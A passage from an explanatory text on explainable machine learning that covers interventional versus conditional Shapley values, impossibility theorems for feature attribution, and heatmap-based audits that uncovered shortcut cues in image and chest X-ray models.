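| Interventional Shapley values | 3 | −2 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

The conditional values are equal because neither feature is useful on its own for this patient. A lung brightness of 3 could mean a sick patient with exposure 2 or a healthy one with exposure 4, so the expected output given lung brightness alone is 0. It is also 0 given the corner alone.

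Looking only at the top-ranked feature doesn't solve the problem. If the corner registered a third of the exposure, the best model would be x1 − 3·x2, and the corner would rank first, with three times the weight of the lungs.

Whether these scores are mistakes depends on what question they are meant to answer. Brightening the corner by 1 lowers the output by 1, so the model does rely on it. Wilming and colleagues, however, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, because they think people read "important" that way. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant if changing it would not change the outcome itself. The corner is irrelevant in this sense, because its brightness on the film does not affect the patient's health. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that even a counterfactual explanation may suggest changing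 a suppressor, which would have no effect on the real outcome.

An explanation can give a suppressor, such as the corner of an X-ray film, a score similar to a hospital marker's. Unlike the marker, the corner remains useful at any hospital where exposure affects the whole film equally.

The last row of the table shows Haufe's remedy, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. It gives the corner a score of zero because it uses the data as well as the model. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the remedy to non-linear models by fitting a simple linear model around each input and transforming its weights. This reduced false positives on a benchmark with known answers. However, the remedy gives a nonzero score to any feature that varies with the output, even one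 the model never uses.

It is hard to say how often suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports the same problem in simulations but predicts that the size of the effect will differ a lot between applications.

An explanation can also make the opposite error, giving a low importance score to a variable that is highly correlated with the outcome. *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) shows this with random forests and neural networks trained on simulated data with known causal links. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a cue is absent from the data. Vowels recommends measuring each variable's association with the outcome directly.

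### A copy the model never uses

Suppose a model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but x2 always equals x1. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through the case where the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above its average. The Shapley values divide that 0.5 between the features.

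If x1 becomes known first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, and learning x2 afterwards adds nothing. The two versions differ when x2 becomes known first. The conditional version fills in x1 from matching cases, so x1 must be 1 and the expected output again rises to 1. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each feature 0.25 in this version. The interventional version fills in x1 at random, so knowing x2 changes nothing, and x1 gets the full 0.5.

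Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional result wrong. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to set it and leave the others as they were. The popular SHAP software had defined its scores as conditional but approximated them with interventional scores, which Janzing and colleagues consider the correct ones.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, defend the conditional version. They trained a network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The original and retrained networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. The retrained network's interventional score for sex was zero, but its conditional score was similar to the original's.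 An auditor who used the interventional score would have cleared the retrained network, even though it treated men and women almost exactly as the original did.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* tested interventional and conditional Shapley values, each on a task that suits it. For a model of loan defaults, the researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average one by one, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, which lists only features that the model uses. The other task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking recovered more of these genes, because the model had picked some genes from each correlated group and ignored the rest.

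Another difficulty is that conditional values depend on which features the user lists, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Suppose the output is A × B, where A and B are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. When both are 1, each gets a value of 1/2. If the user adds C, an exact copy of B, then A gets 2/3 while B and C get 1/6 each. A now seems four times as important as B, although the predictions are the same.

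Interventional Shapley values are more useful than conditional ones to a developer looking for shortcuts. In the earlier example with x1 = y and x2 = 3y, one model could output x1 and another x2/3. The two models agree on all the data, so their conditional values are identical, with half the score for each feature, and cannot show which model uses the cue. Interventional values put the whole score on the feature the model uses. Conditional values also help when someone has removed a sensitive feature and wants to know whether the model gets the same information from elsewhere.

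### Inputs that could not occur

Interventional Shapley values can distinguish those two models only by evaluating them on inputs such as (1, −3), which never occur in the data. Any method that changes one of several correlated features has this problem. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of teenage grandmothers, who appear when a method combines one person's age with another's family. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a dataset that includes x3 = x1 × x2 as an extra feature, where changing x3 alone nearly always breaks the equation.

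Training barely constrains a model's outputs for such inputs, so the scores may reflect behaviour that never affects a real case. Frye and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which 99% of cases followed one pattern and the outliers broke it in their first five features. Their detector found every outlier, so the correct explanation was those five features. Interventional Shapley values failed to rank them as the top five for a quarter of outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. Conditional Shapley values made far fewer errors. The interventional method had created new outliers by mixing features from different cases.

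A developer can also hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature, such as race, by making the model behave differently on unrealistic inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes such models. They relied only on the sensitive feature for realistic inputs, but their Shapley values gave it no importance.

Checking a heatmap by deleting pixels raises the same doubt. Sundararajan and colleagues note that the output may drop simply because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

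Some unusual combinations are still realistic. The two-hospital pool includes some sick patients with hospital B's marker, so replacing the whole marker on a sick hospital A patient's X-ray with hospital B's produces an image like theirs. Replacing a random half of the pixels produces an image that no hospital would take. The quality of the evidence therefore depends heavily on how the researcher changes the input.

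### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the usual Shapley values. Here, a method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline, which may be one input or a whole dataset. It is linear if, when the model's output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the entire model.

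The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some range around its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around that value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest.
- The model could have been any of a rich class of functions, which can follow any pattern the user wants to detect inside the range and bend freely, in straight pieces, outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

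Now take any rule that uses the scores to decide whether the model responds to the feature. Its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of flagging a model that responds, and its *specificity* is its lowest chance of clearing a model that does not. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If the rule flags each responsive model at least 90% of the time, it also flags at least one unresponsive model at least 90% of the time. A user who ignored the scores and flagged models at random 90% of the time would do just as well.

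A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the input is x = 0, the range of interest runs from −1 to 1, and the baseline is the single point 5. By completeness, the feature's score must be f(0) − f(5). One model outputs 0 throughout the range and another outputs x, so only the second responds to the feature there. If both models output −2 at x = 5, the feature scores 2 in both. If both output 0 there instead, it scores 0 in both. The score therefore depends on a point outside the range that is irrelevant to the user's question. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because when such a model uses only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature model.

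So we can't conclude from a zero score that the model ignores a pixel in the hospital marker, or from a large score that small changes to the pixel affect the model's output. The theorem doesn't directly cover a cue that is either present or absent, because it applies only to features with more than a few possible values. It is also a worst-case result, and real training might not produce the worst-case models.

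To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They changed individual features to find out which ones mattered, then tried to predict the results from each method's scores. Predictions from integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, whereas a user looking for a shortcut usually cares about a whole patch.

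The theorem leaves several options open. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. For small enough changes to the input, the gradient is reliable. For larger changes, the user can skip the scores and run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten pixels of a watermark and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the user needs some idea of which features to test.

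Another theorem, from *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), concerns retraining. Entangled features can have opposite rankings in equally good models. On the data with x1 = y and x2 = 3y, the cue contributed 90% of the output after training from one starting point and 30% after training from another, so a correct ranking puts the cue first for one model and second for the other. No single ranking that orders the two features can therefore match every model. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found rankings that were unstable under retraining in 68% of them.

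One recommendation is to average the scores of at least 25 models and accept ties between interchangeable features. The average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital that has installed a single model still needs to know whether that model uses the marker.

### Entangled concepts and training examples

A concept test can go wrong because the concept's example images are entangled too. Suppose a layer represents a picture with two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, and the class "waterbird" depends only on the first, so the gradient is (1, 0). If the user's example pictures of water nearly all contain waterbirds, the concept vector for "water" may point in the direction (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is then 0.71 for every picture, and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, although the class doesn't depend on the background. Repeating the test with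 new random images won't help, because the pictures of water stay the same. Pictures of water without birds would give a direction closer to (0, 1) and a sensitivity near zero.

Kim and colleagues expect related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to have overlapping vectors, and they suggest comparing such concepts directly. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of the sensitivity, so a concept with a tiny effect on every image can score as high as one with a large effect.

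Entangled features cause a problem in the influence function formula, which uses the inverse of the Hessian H. With x1 = y and x2 = 3y, some changes to the weights have no effect on the training loss, so H has no inverse. A penalty on large weights makes H invertible, but the results then depend on the penalty. A ranking of training examples by influence is also ambiguous. If the most influential examples for a scan all come from sick patients at hospital A, they share both the disease and the marker with that scan, and the ranking does not show which of these made them influential.

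### A location is not a property

Even a heatmap with accurate scores only shows where the model's evidence is. In the pictures of stars and moons, a bright patch over the star could mean that the network used the star's shape, its position or its number of white pixels. Similarly, a patch over a lung could reflect signs of disease or the image grain of a particular scanner.

Some cues have no specific location. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), in explaining the appeal of concept tests, notes that a concept can be encoded across the whole image. Suppose sicker patients' films are brighter overall, and a model outputs the average brightness of an image's 10,000 pixels. The gradient is 1/10,000 at every pixel, so the saliency map is uniform. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give each pixel its own brightness divided by 10,000, so the heatmap is a faint copy of the X-ray, brightest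 over the bones. A radiologist could easily conclude that the model relied on the ribs.

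## Audits of trained image models with heatmaps

Heatmaps have exposed several cues that no one had planted or looked for. The best-known was in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare programs for recognising 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes.

### The tag on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two models on these photographs. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design than today's deep networks. It describes the edges in small patches of a picture, summarises the patches separately for eight overlapping areas (the whole picture, three strips and four quarters), and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL pictures.

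Over all 20 classes, the network had a mean average precision of 72.1, against 60.0 for the older model. Average precision runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that don't. On horses the two models almost tied, at 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older model. From these scores, a developer would have concluded that the older model was unusually good at recognizing horses.

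Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heatmaps for both models with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's were brightest over the lower left corner, where a small line of text gave the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these pictures came from the same horse-themed website.

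When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the picture "horse". It also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in tagged test pictures than in untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network.

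The edits are stronger evidence than the heatmaps, especially since, according to *Feature salience* (2026), heatmaps assign importance to watermarks even when these carry no information about the class. But without the heatmaps, nobody would have known which edit to try, because the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

A model can rely on a rare cue with little effect on its accuracy. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes models trained to tell horses from zebras using pictures, some of which had a watermark. At a watermarking rate of 25%, accuracy with and without the watermark differed by only 3.6 percentage points, but the watermark already ranked near the top of 12 picture segments by average heatmap score.

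Besides the tag, the Fisher vector classifier used water as a shortcut. It recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture, and parts of a boat that hid the water or the horizon counted against the label. It labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". To measure reliance on the background, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the average positive score of the pixels outside the object's outline box by the average inside it. In most classes, the ratio was much lower for the network than for the Fisher vector classifier. The main exceptions were chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together.

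They suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector classifier has separate inputs for each area of the picture, so a tag that is always near the same corner produces a strong, consistent signal in a few of them. The network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. This fits the theory that a model's starting point and design help determine which cue it uses, but the two models differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

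### From single heatmaps to clusters

Someone has to look at each heatmap, which is slow, and a cue that affects a fifth of one class is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture in the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same size, such as a 20 × 20 grid, by adding up the scores in each cell.
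3. Link each heatmap to the few others that it most resembles, and use the links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
4. Check how clearly the clusters separate, to decide which classes deserve a closer look.

A person then looks for what the pictures and heatmaps in each cluster have in common and judges whether it is a legitimate basis for the prediction.

The third and fourth steps use *spectral clustering*. Let wij be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Put these values in a matrix W, and put the number of links of each heatmap on the diagonal of another matrix D. The method then computes the eigenvalues of

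L = D − W

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a particular direction. This matrix has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups with no links between them.

Suppose there are six heatmaps in two groups of three, with links between all the members of a group and none across. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean two groups. If one link is added across the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Now only one is exactly zero, but the large jump from 0.44 to 3 still points to two clusters. Real heatmaps are rarely separated perfectly, so SpRAy looks for such a jump, called an *eigengap*. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

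For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the analysis revealed four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting a source tag on a portrait-format picture
- detecting hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events
- detecting a source tag on a landscape-format picture

The tag accounts for two of the clusters because its position on the shrunken grid depends on the picture's format. The network's heatmaps for the same pictures formed a single cluster, which did not isolate the tag. Clustering the pictures themselves did not isolate it either, because the tag covers few pixels and the pictures grouped by colour and composition.

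SpRAy also revealed a cue that Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they checked the network's heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. In one cluster of aeroplane pictures, the bright areas of the heatmaps were along the top and bottom edges. The network only accepted square inputs, so its developers had shrunk each photograph and filled the empty space by repeating the pixels at the border. For photographs of aeroplanes in flight, this usually added bands of plain blue above and below.

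To test whether the network relied on the bands, Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the space in other ways. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score most, followed by a plain band in a random colour and then one in sky blue. On pictures without an aeroplane, plain bands of a suitable colour raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network still recognised aeroplanes mostly by the aeroplane itself, but they warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky might set off many false alarms.

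Comparing accuracy with and without a suspected cue would not have shown whether a model relied on it. Both models did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network's heatmaps were bright over the horse and the rider's knees but not over the hurdles. It may have done better on these pictures because they tend to show a horse in mid-jump from the front. The conclusion about hurdles is less certain than their result for the tag because they inferred it from heatmaps, not from edited pictures.

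### Searching all of ImageNet

The most widely used version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, compared with 20 in PASCAL VOC. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 for *harmful* spurious features, meaning features that are enough by themselves to make the model predict a class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder may be useful context for recognizing a hummingbird, but it is a harmful feature if the model labels an empty feeder "hummingbird".

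Their search used the network's internal activity more than its heatmaps. In the last layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the activity of 2,048 neurons. Neuhaus and colleagues regrouped this sum into components, using principal component analysis on the training pictures of that class:

score of the class = α1(x) + α2(x) + … + a constant

Each component αl captures one way in which the pictures of the class differ. For hummingbirds, one component was large when the picture contained a feeder. A feeder was fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%.

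They also generated a picture for each component, starting from plain grey and making limited changes to increase the component as much as possible. This works only with a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes, because with an ordinary network the result looks like noise. The picture for the feeder component showed a feeder and no bird.

A researcher then looked at the ten components per class whose generated pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. Next to each were the five training pictures with the highest values for that component, and their heatmaps. The researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the five training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps were bright mostly away from the class object. Each class took about 45 seconds, and all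 of ImageNet took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed that such features could be harmful by collecting real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet models of the time gave these the wrong label. For example, they labelled pictures of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though ImageNet has a class for bees. This is good evidence that networks other than the one used in the search also relied on these cues. We can't infer from it how often the mistake would happen in practice, because Neuhaus and colleagues used the components to find the photographs.

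Having a component for each cue also made it possible to correct the models. If α2 stands for the feeder, one can subtract it from the class score whenever it is positive. This simple way of projecting a cue out of a network reduced the models' dependence on the cues without retraining and had a negligible effect on test accuracy.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

In all these audits, a person had to decide which patterns were shortcuts. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) automate part of this decision when the auditor already suspects an attribute, such as gender in a model that predicts hair colour.

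They compare the audited model with two others. A reference model learns the same task from data in which the attribute and the label are roughly balanced, and an attribute model learns to predict the attribute. For each picture, they compute a heatmap from each of the three models, divide it into a grid, and rank the cells by score. Call the resulting lists of ranks u for the audited model, w for the reference model and v for the attribute model. The shortcut score is

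ρ = corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the best linear predictions of u and v from w. The score is high if the audited model's heatmap resembles the attribute model's in ways that the reference model's heatmap does not explain. Each cell contributes separately to the correlation, so the calculation also yields a map of where the resemblance is. Exchanging the roles of v and w gives a second map, for the evidence that the audited model shares with the reference model.

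An earlier version of the method combined all the pictures before comparing the models, which can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different pictures. Achara and colleagues instead sort the maps for individual pictures into eight recurring patterns, and a picture can show several at once.

In CelebA, the task maps were concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture, which mostly shows clothing or background. Of the ten pictures most typical of one group, the model misclassified nine. Nine of the ten showed men and eight showed people with blond hair, though blond men made up only 5% of the training pictures. Across five datasets, including X-rays and photographs of skin, auditors who inspected the 20% of new pictures ranked as riskiest using the groups would have found well over 20% of the errors.

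Achara and colleagues also covered an eighth of each picture to test whether the maps had identified regions that mattered. In nine of the ten combinations of dataset and network type, covering the task regions reduced accuracy more than covering random regions did. Covering the shortcut regions often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but did not consistently narrow the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. One would expect the gap to narrow if the maps had cleanly isolated the shortcut. The task maps therefore seem more trustworthy than the shortcut maps, perhaps because task and shortcut evidence often overlap in the picture.

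The method is also narrower in scope than SpRAy, because it shows only where a known attribute might be affecting the model, and it needs that attribute recorded for the training data. It would not have detected the horse tag unless someone had already thought of tags. Achara and colleagues also deliberately strengthened the correlations in the training data, so their models were not typical.

### Models that learned without labels

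Many image systems now start from a model that someone else trained on a huge image collection without class labels. The model turns a picture x into a list of numbers Φ(x), called the picture's *representation*, and developers train small classifiers on these representations. If the representations emphasise an unintended cue, every classifier trained on them may come to rely on it.

There is no class score to explain in such a model, so Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, explain similarity instead. They measure how similar two pictures are to the model by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the products. Their method, BiLRP, divides this total among pairs of regions, one from each picture:

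BiLRP = Σk LRP(Φk(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φk(x′))

For each number k in the representation, the method computes one heatmap per picture by layer-wise relevance propagation. It then multiplies every score in the first heatmap by every score in the second, an operation written as ⊗. Suppose one number is 3 for the first X-ray (2 from printed text and 1 from the lungs) and 4 for the second (3 from text and 1 from the lungs). It contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to the similarity. Of this, 2 × 3 = 6 comes from text paired with text, 1 × 1 = 1 from lungs paired with lungs, and the remaining 5 from mixed pairs.

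Kauffmann and colleagues applied this method to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical scans. CLIP is an image model that learns by matching pictures to the text that accompanies them. The researchers combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 from a collection on GitHub. All of the COVID-19 cases came from the GitHub collection. A classifier that used PubMedCLIP's representations reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans.

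That figure doesn't show how much the classifier's accuracy differed between the sources. It was right about every NIH scan but wrongly flagged 40% of the negative scans from GitHub, a rough estimate because the test set had only 25 of them. When Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP on pairs of COVID-positive scans, much of the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. They conclude that the representation's emphasis on text makes it hard for the classifier to separate GitHub's positive and negative scans. BiLRP pointed to this problem without any record of where the scans came from, while comparing error rates by source would have required one.

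The experiment on trucks gives more direct evidence that the emphasis on text causes errors. In pairs of ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity score partly to a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck, then added a logo to every test picture. The accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of an ordinary network trained with labels fell from 83.8% to 83.2%. Of two other models trained without labels, SimCLR lost 0.3 points and Barlow Twins lost none. After Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy with the logo was 85.0%.

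SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In pictures of people holding fish, their similarity scores came mostly from the people. On test pictures that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, SimCLR's accuracy at distinguishing 16 kinds of fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, and Barlow Twins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these differences more to the training objectives than to the data. Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture with its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise different crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is usually enough for that.

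Their last example is a detector of manufacturing defects. It learns only from pictures of flawless products, such as bottles and pills, and scores each new picture based on its distance from the most similar flawless ones. It reports a defect if the score passes a threshold. The heatmaps looked fairly reassuring, with most of the score on the actual defect and a smaller part spread over the background.

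To examine the background scores, Kauffmann and colleagues rewrote each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and converted it back. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets them assign scores to the patterns as well as to the pixels. The background scores came mostly from the finest patterns, a kind of visual noise. They then replaced the program that shrank the pictures with a better one that smooths the transitions between neighbouring pixels. The noise disappeared, the scores fell, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the pictures before they reached the detector almost eliminated the difference between the two shrinking programs.

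The analysis revealed the noise because Kauffmann and colleagues chose a way of describing the picture in which it was a separate feature.

### When the clusters miss the cue

An audit is most useful if it leads to a better model. Many correction methods require labels showing which training pictures contain the cue, and SpRAy can in principle supply them. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested how well this works when data are scarce and the correlation is very strong.

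They used five image tasks:

- artificial pictures of a dark or bright square, with the brightness of the background as the cue
- smiling in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the cue
- blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the cue
- cancer in tissue samples from the Camelyon17 collection, with the colour cast of two hospitals as the cue
- the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue

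For each of the first four datasets, Delzer and Bender made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of pictures in both classes. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly by cue and the other was split 98% to 2%. Each minority group therefore had only 8 training and 2 validation pictures. The follicle dataset was small and already biased, so they used it unchanged.

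They trained a standard network on each of the nine datasets and then tried to correct it in five ways:

- *Deep feature reweighting* again retrains the last layer, in most cases here on only 8 pictures from each group.
- *Group DRO* continues training with more weight on the groups where the error is highest.
- *P-ClArC* finds the direction inside the network that represents the cue and projects it out.
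- *RR-ClArC* retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) generates edited pictures that change the network's answer. A teacher checks them, and those whose correct label has not changed go back into the training data.

The first four need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran them with the true labels and again with labels from SpRAy. CFKD needs none. They measured the average of the accuracies in the four groups. In the table, the first number in each pair is the result with true labels and the second with SpRAy labels:

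| Dataset | Uncorrected | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1 / 52.1% | 61.3 / 64.2% | 78.6 / 76.1% | 79.6 / 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9 / 68.8% | 77.1 / 76.8% | 85.2 / 76.2% | 92.4 / 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5 / 54.0% | 56.3 / 59.6% | 65.9 / 64.6% | 68.7 / 57.0% | 79.6% |
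| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8 / 77.5% | 81.0 / 77.0% | 81.5 / 76.5% | 75.1 / 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7 / 76.1% | 79.2 / 73.5% | 76.6 / 78.3% | 79.8 / 68.8% | 83.9% |

The SpRAy labels gave worse results than the true labels in 14 of the 20 comparisons, by up to 11.7 percentage points. The exceptions are probably mostly noise. On the symmetric squares, for example, RR-ClArC did 7.2 points better with the SpRAy labels, even though they were almost identical to the true ones. Delzer and Bender chose between versions of each model by their accuracy on the validation pictures, and with only two pictures in a minority group, one lucky guess could determine which version they chose.

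CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would have to check every edited picture, which would be expensive. Bender is one of the method's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The table leaves out both versions of the blond hair task, the asymmetric smiling task and the symmetric tissue task because SpRAy produced no adequate labels for them. Its labels for the squares were nearly perfect, but those for the symmetric smiling task were poor in the group where they mattered. Of the 30 pictures SpRAy put in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, only 6 belonged there.

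That result surprised Delzer and Bender, since the original demonstration of SpRAy used a watermark. But the horse tag in that demonstration was either present or absent, and appeared on a fifth of the class. Their watermark was on every picture and varied continuously in opacity, and only 2% of each class broke the pattern. Gender was harder still, because a network can infer it from many features, such as beards, make-up and face shape, and these do not produce one consistent kind of heatmap.

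Sometimes SpRAy found a different pattern. In the tissue samples, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of a few images, all in the same class. In the blond hair task, it often grouped them by background colour. These patterns may have been real shortcuts that Delzer and Bender had not intended, but they had no labels to check this.

The successful cases took a lot of work as well. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps. They also had to try many settings, most importantly which layer of the network to take the scores from. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, and one of the last layers worked best for most other tasks. Heatmaps that looked clear to a person did not reliably produce better clusters. Delzer and Bender could tell when a setting had worked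 because they knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge would have arrived at the same clusters.

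## Case studies in medical imaging

The example of the two hospitals closely resembles a real case involving chest X-rays, and researchers have found unintended cues in several other medical datasets. Most of these studies report a model's *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

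### Pneumonia at two hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) suspected that a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals might use the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia. They pooled 42,396 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of them positive for pneumonia, with 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 1.2% of them positive. They used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's patient care network as an external test set.

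The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays pooled from its two training sources, Mount Sinai and the NIH, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. On the held-out X-rays from each training source alone, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. It ranked patients much better in the pooled set, presumably because it could use their hospital as a cue. Harder cases could explain the lower AUC on the Indiana X-rays, but not the gap between the pooled and single-source results.

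A rule that ignores the X-ray and scores every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient has an AUC of about 0.86 on the pooled test set. About 92% of the pneumonia cases there came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. The AUC is the average of those two figures because the rule has only two possible scores.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both training sources. Its heatmaps often highlighted a small metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Since these heatmaps explain the hospital network, they show that the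 information was available, but not whether the pneumonia network used it.

To test that, the researchers changed the training data. They drew 10,000 patients from each source, five times over, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varying only how the cases were divided:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
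| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on the pooled test and seemed to do worse in Indiana. When disease rates were equal across the hospitals, the gap between the two tests nearly disappeared. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were positive, but the trend in the pooled results is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a cue.

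Training at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid this. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues inspected the images by hand and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored the emergency department's images with the colours inverted.

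### Hip fractures and the scanner

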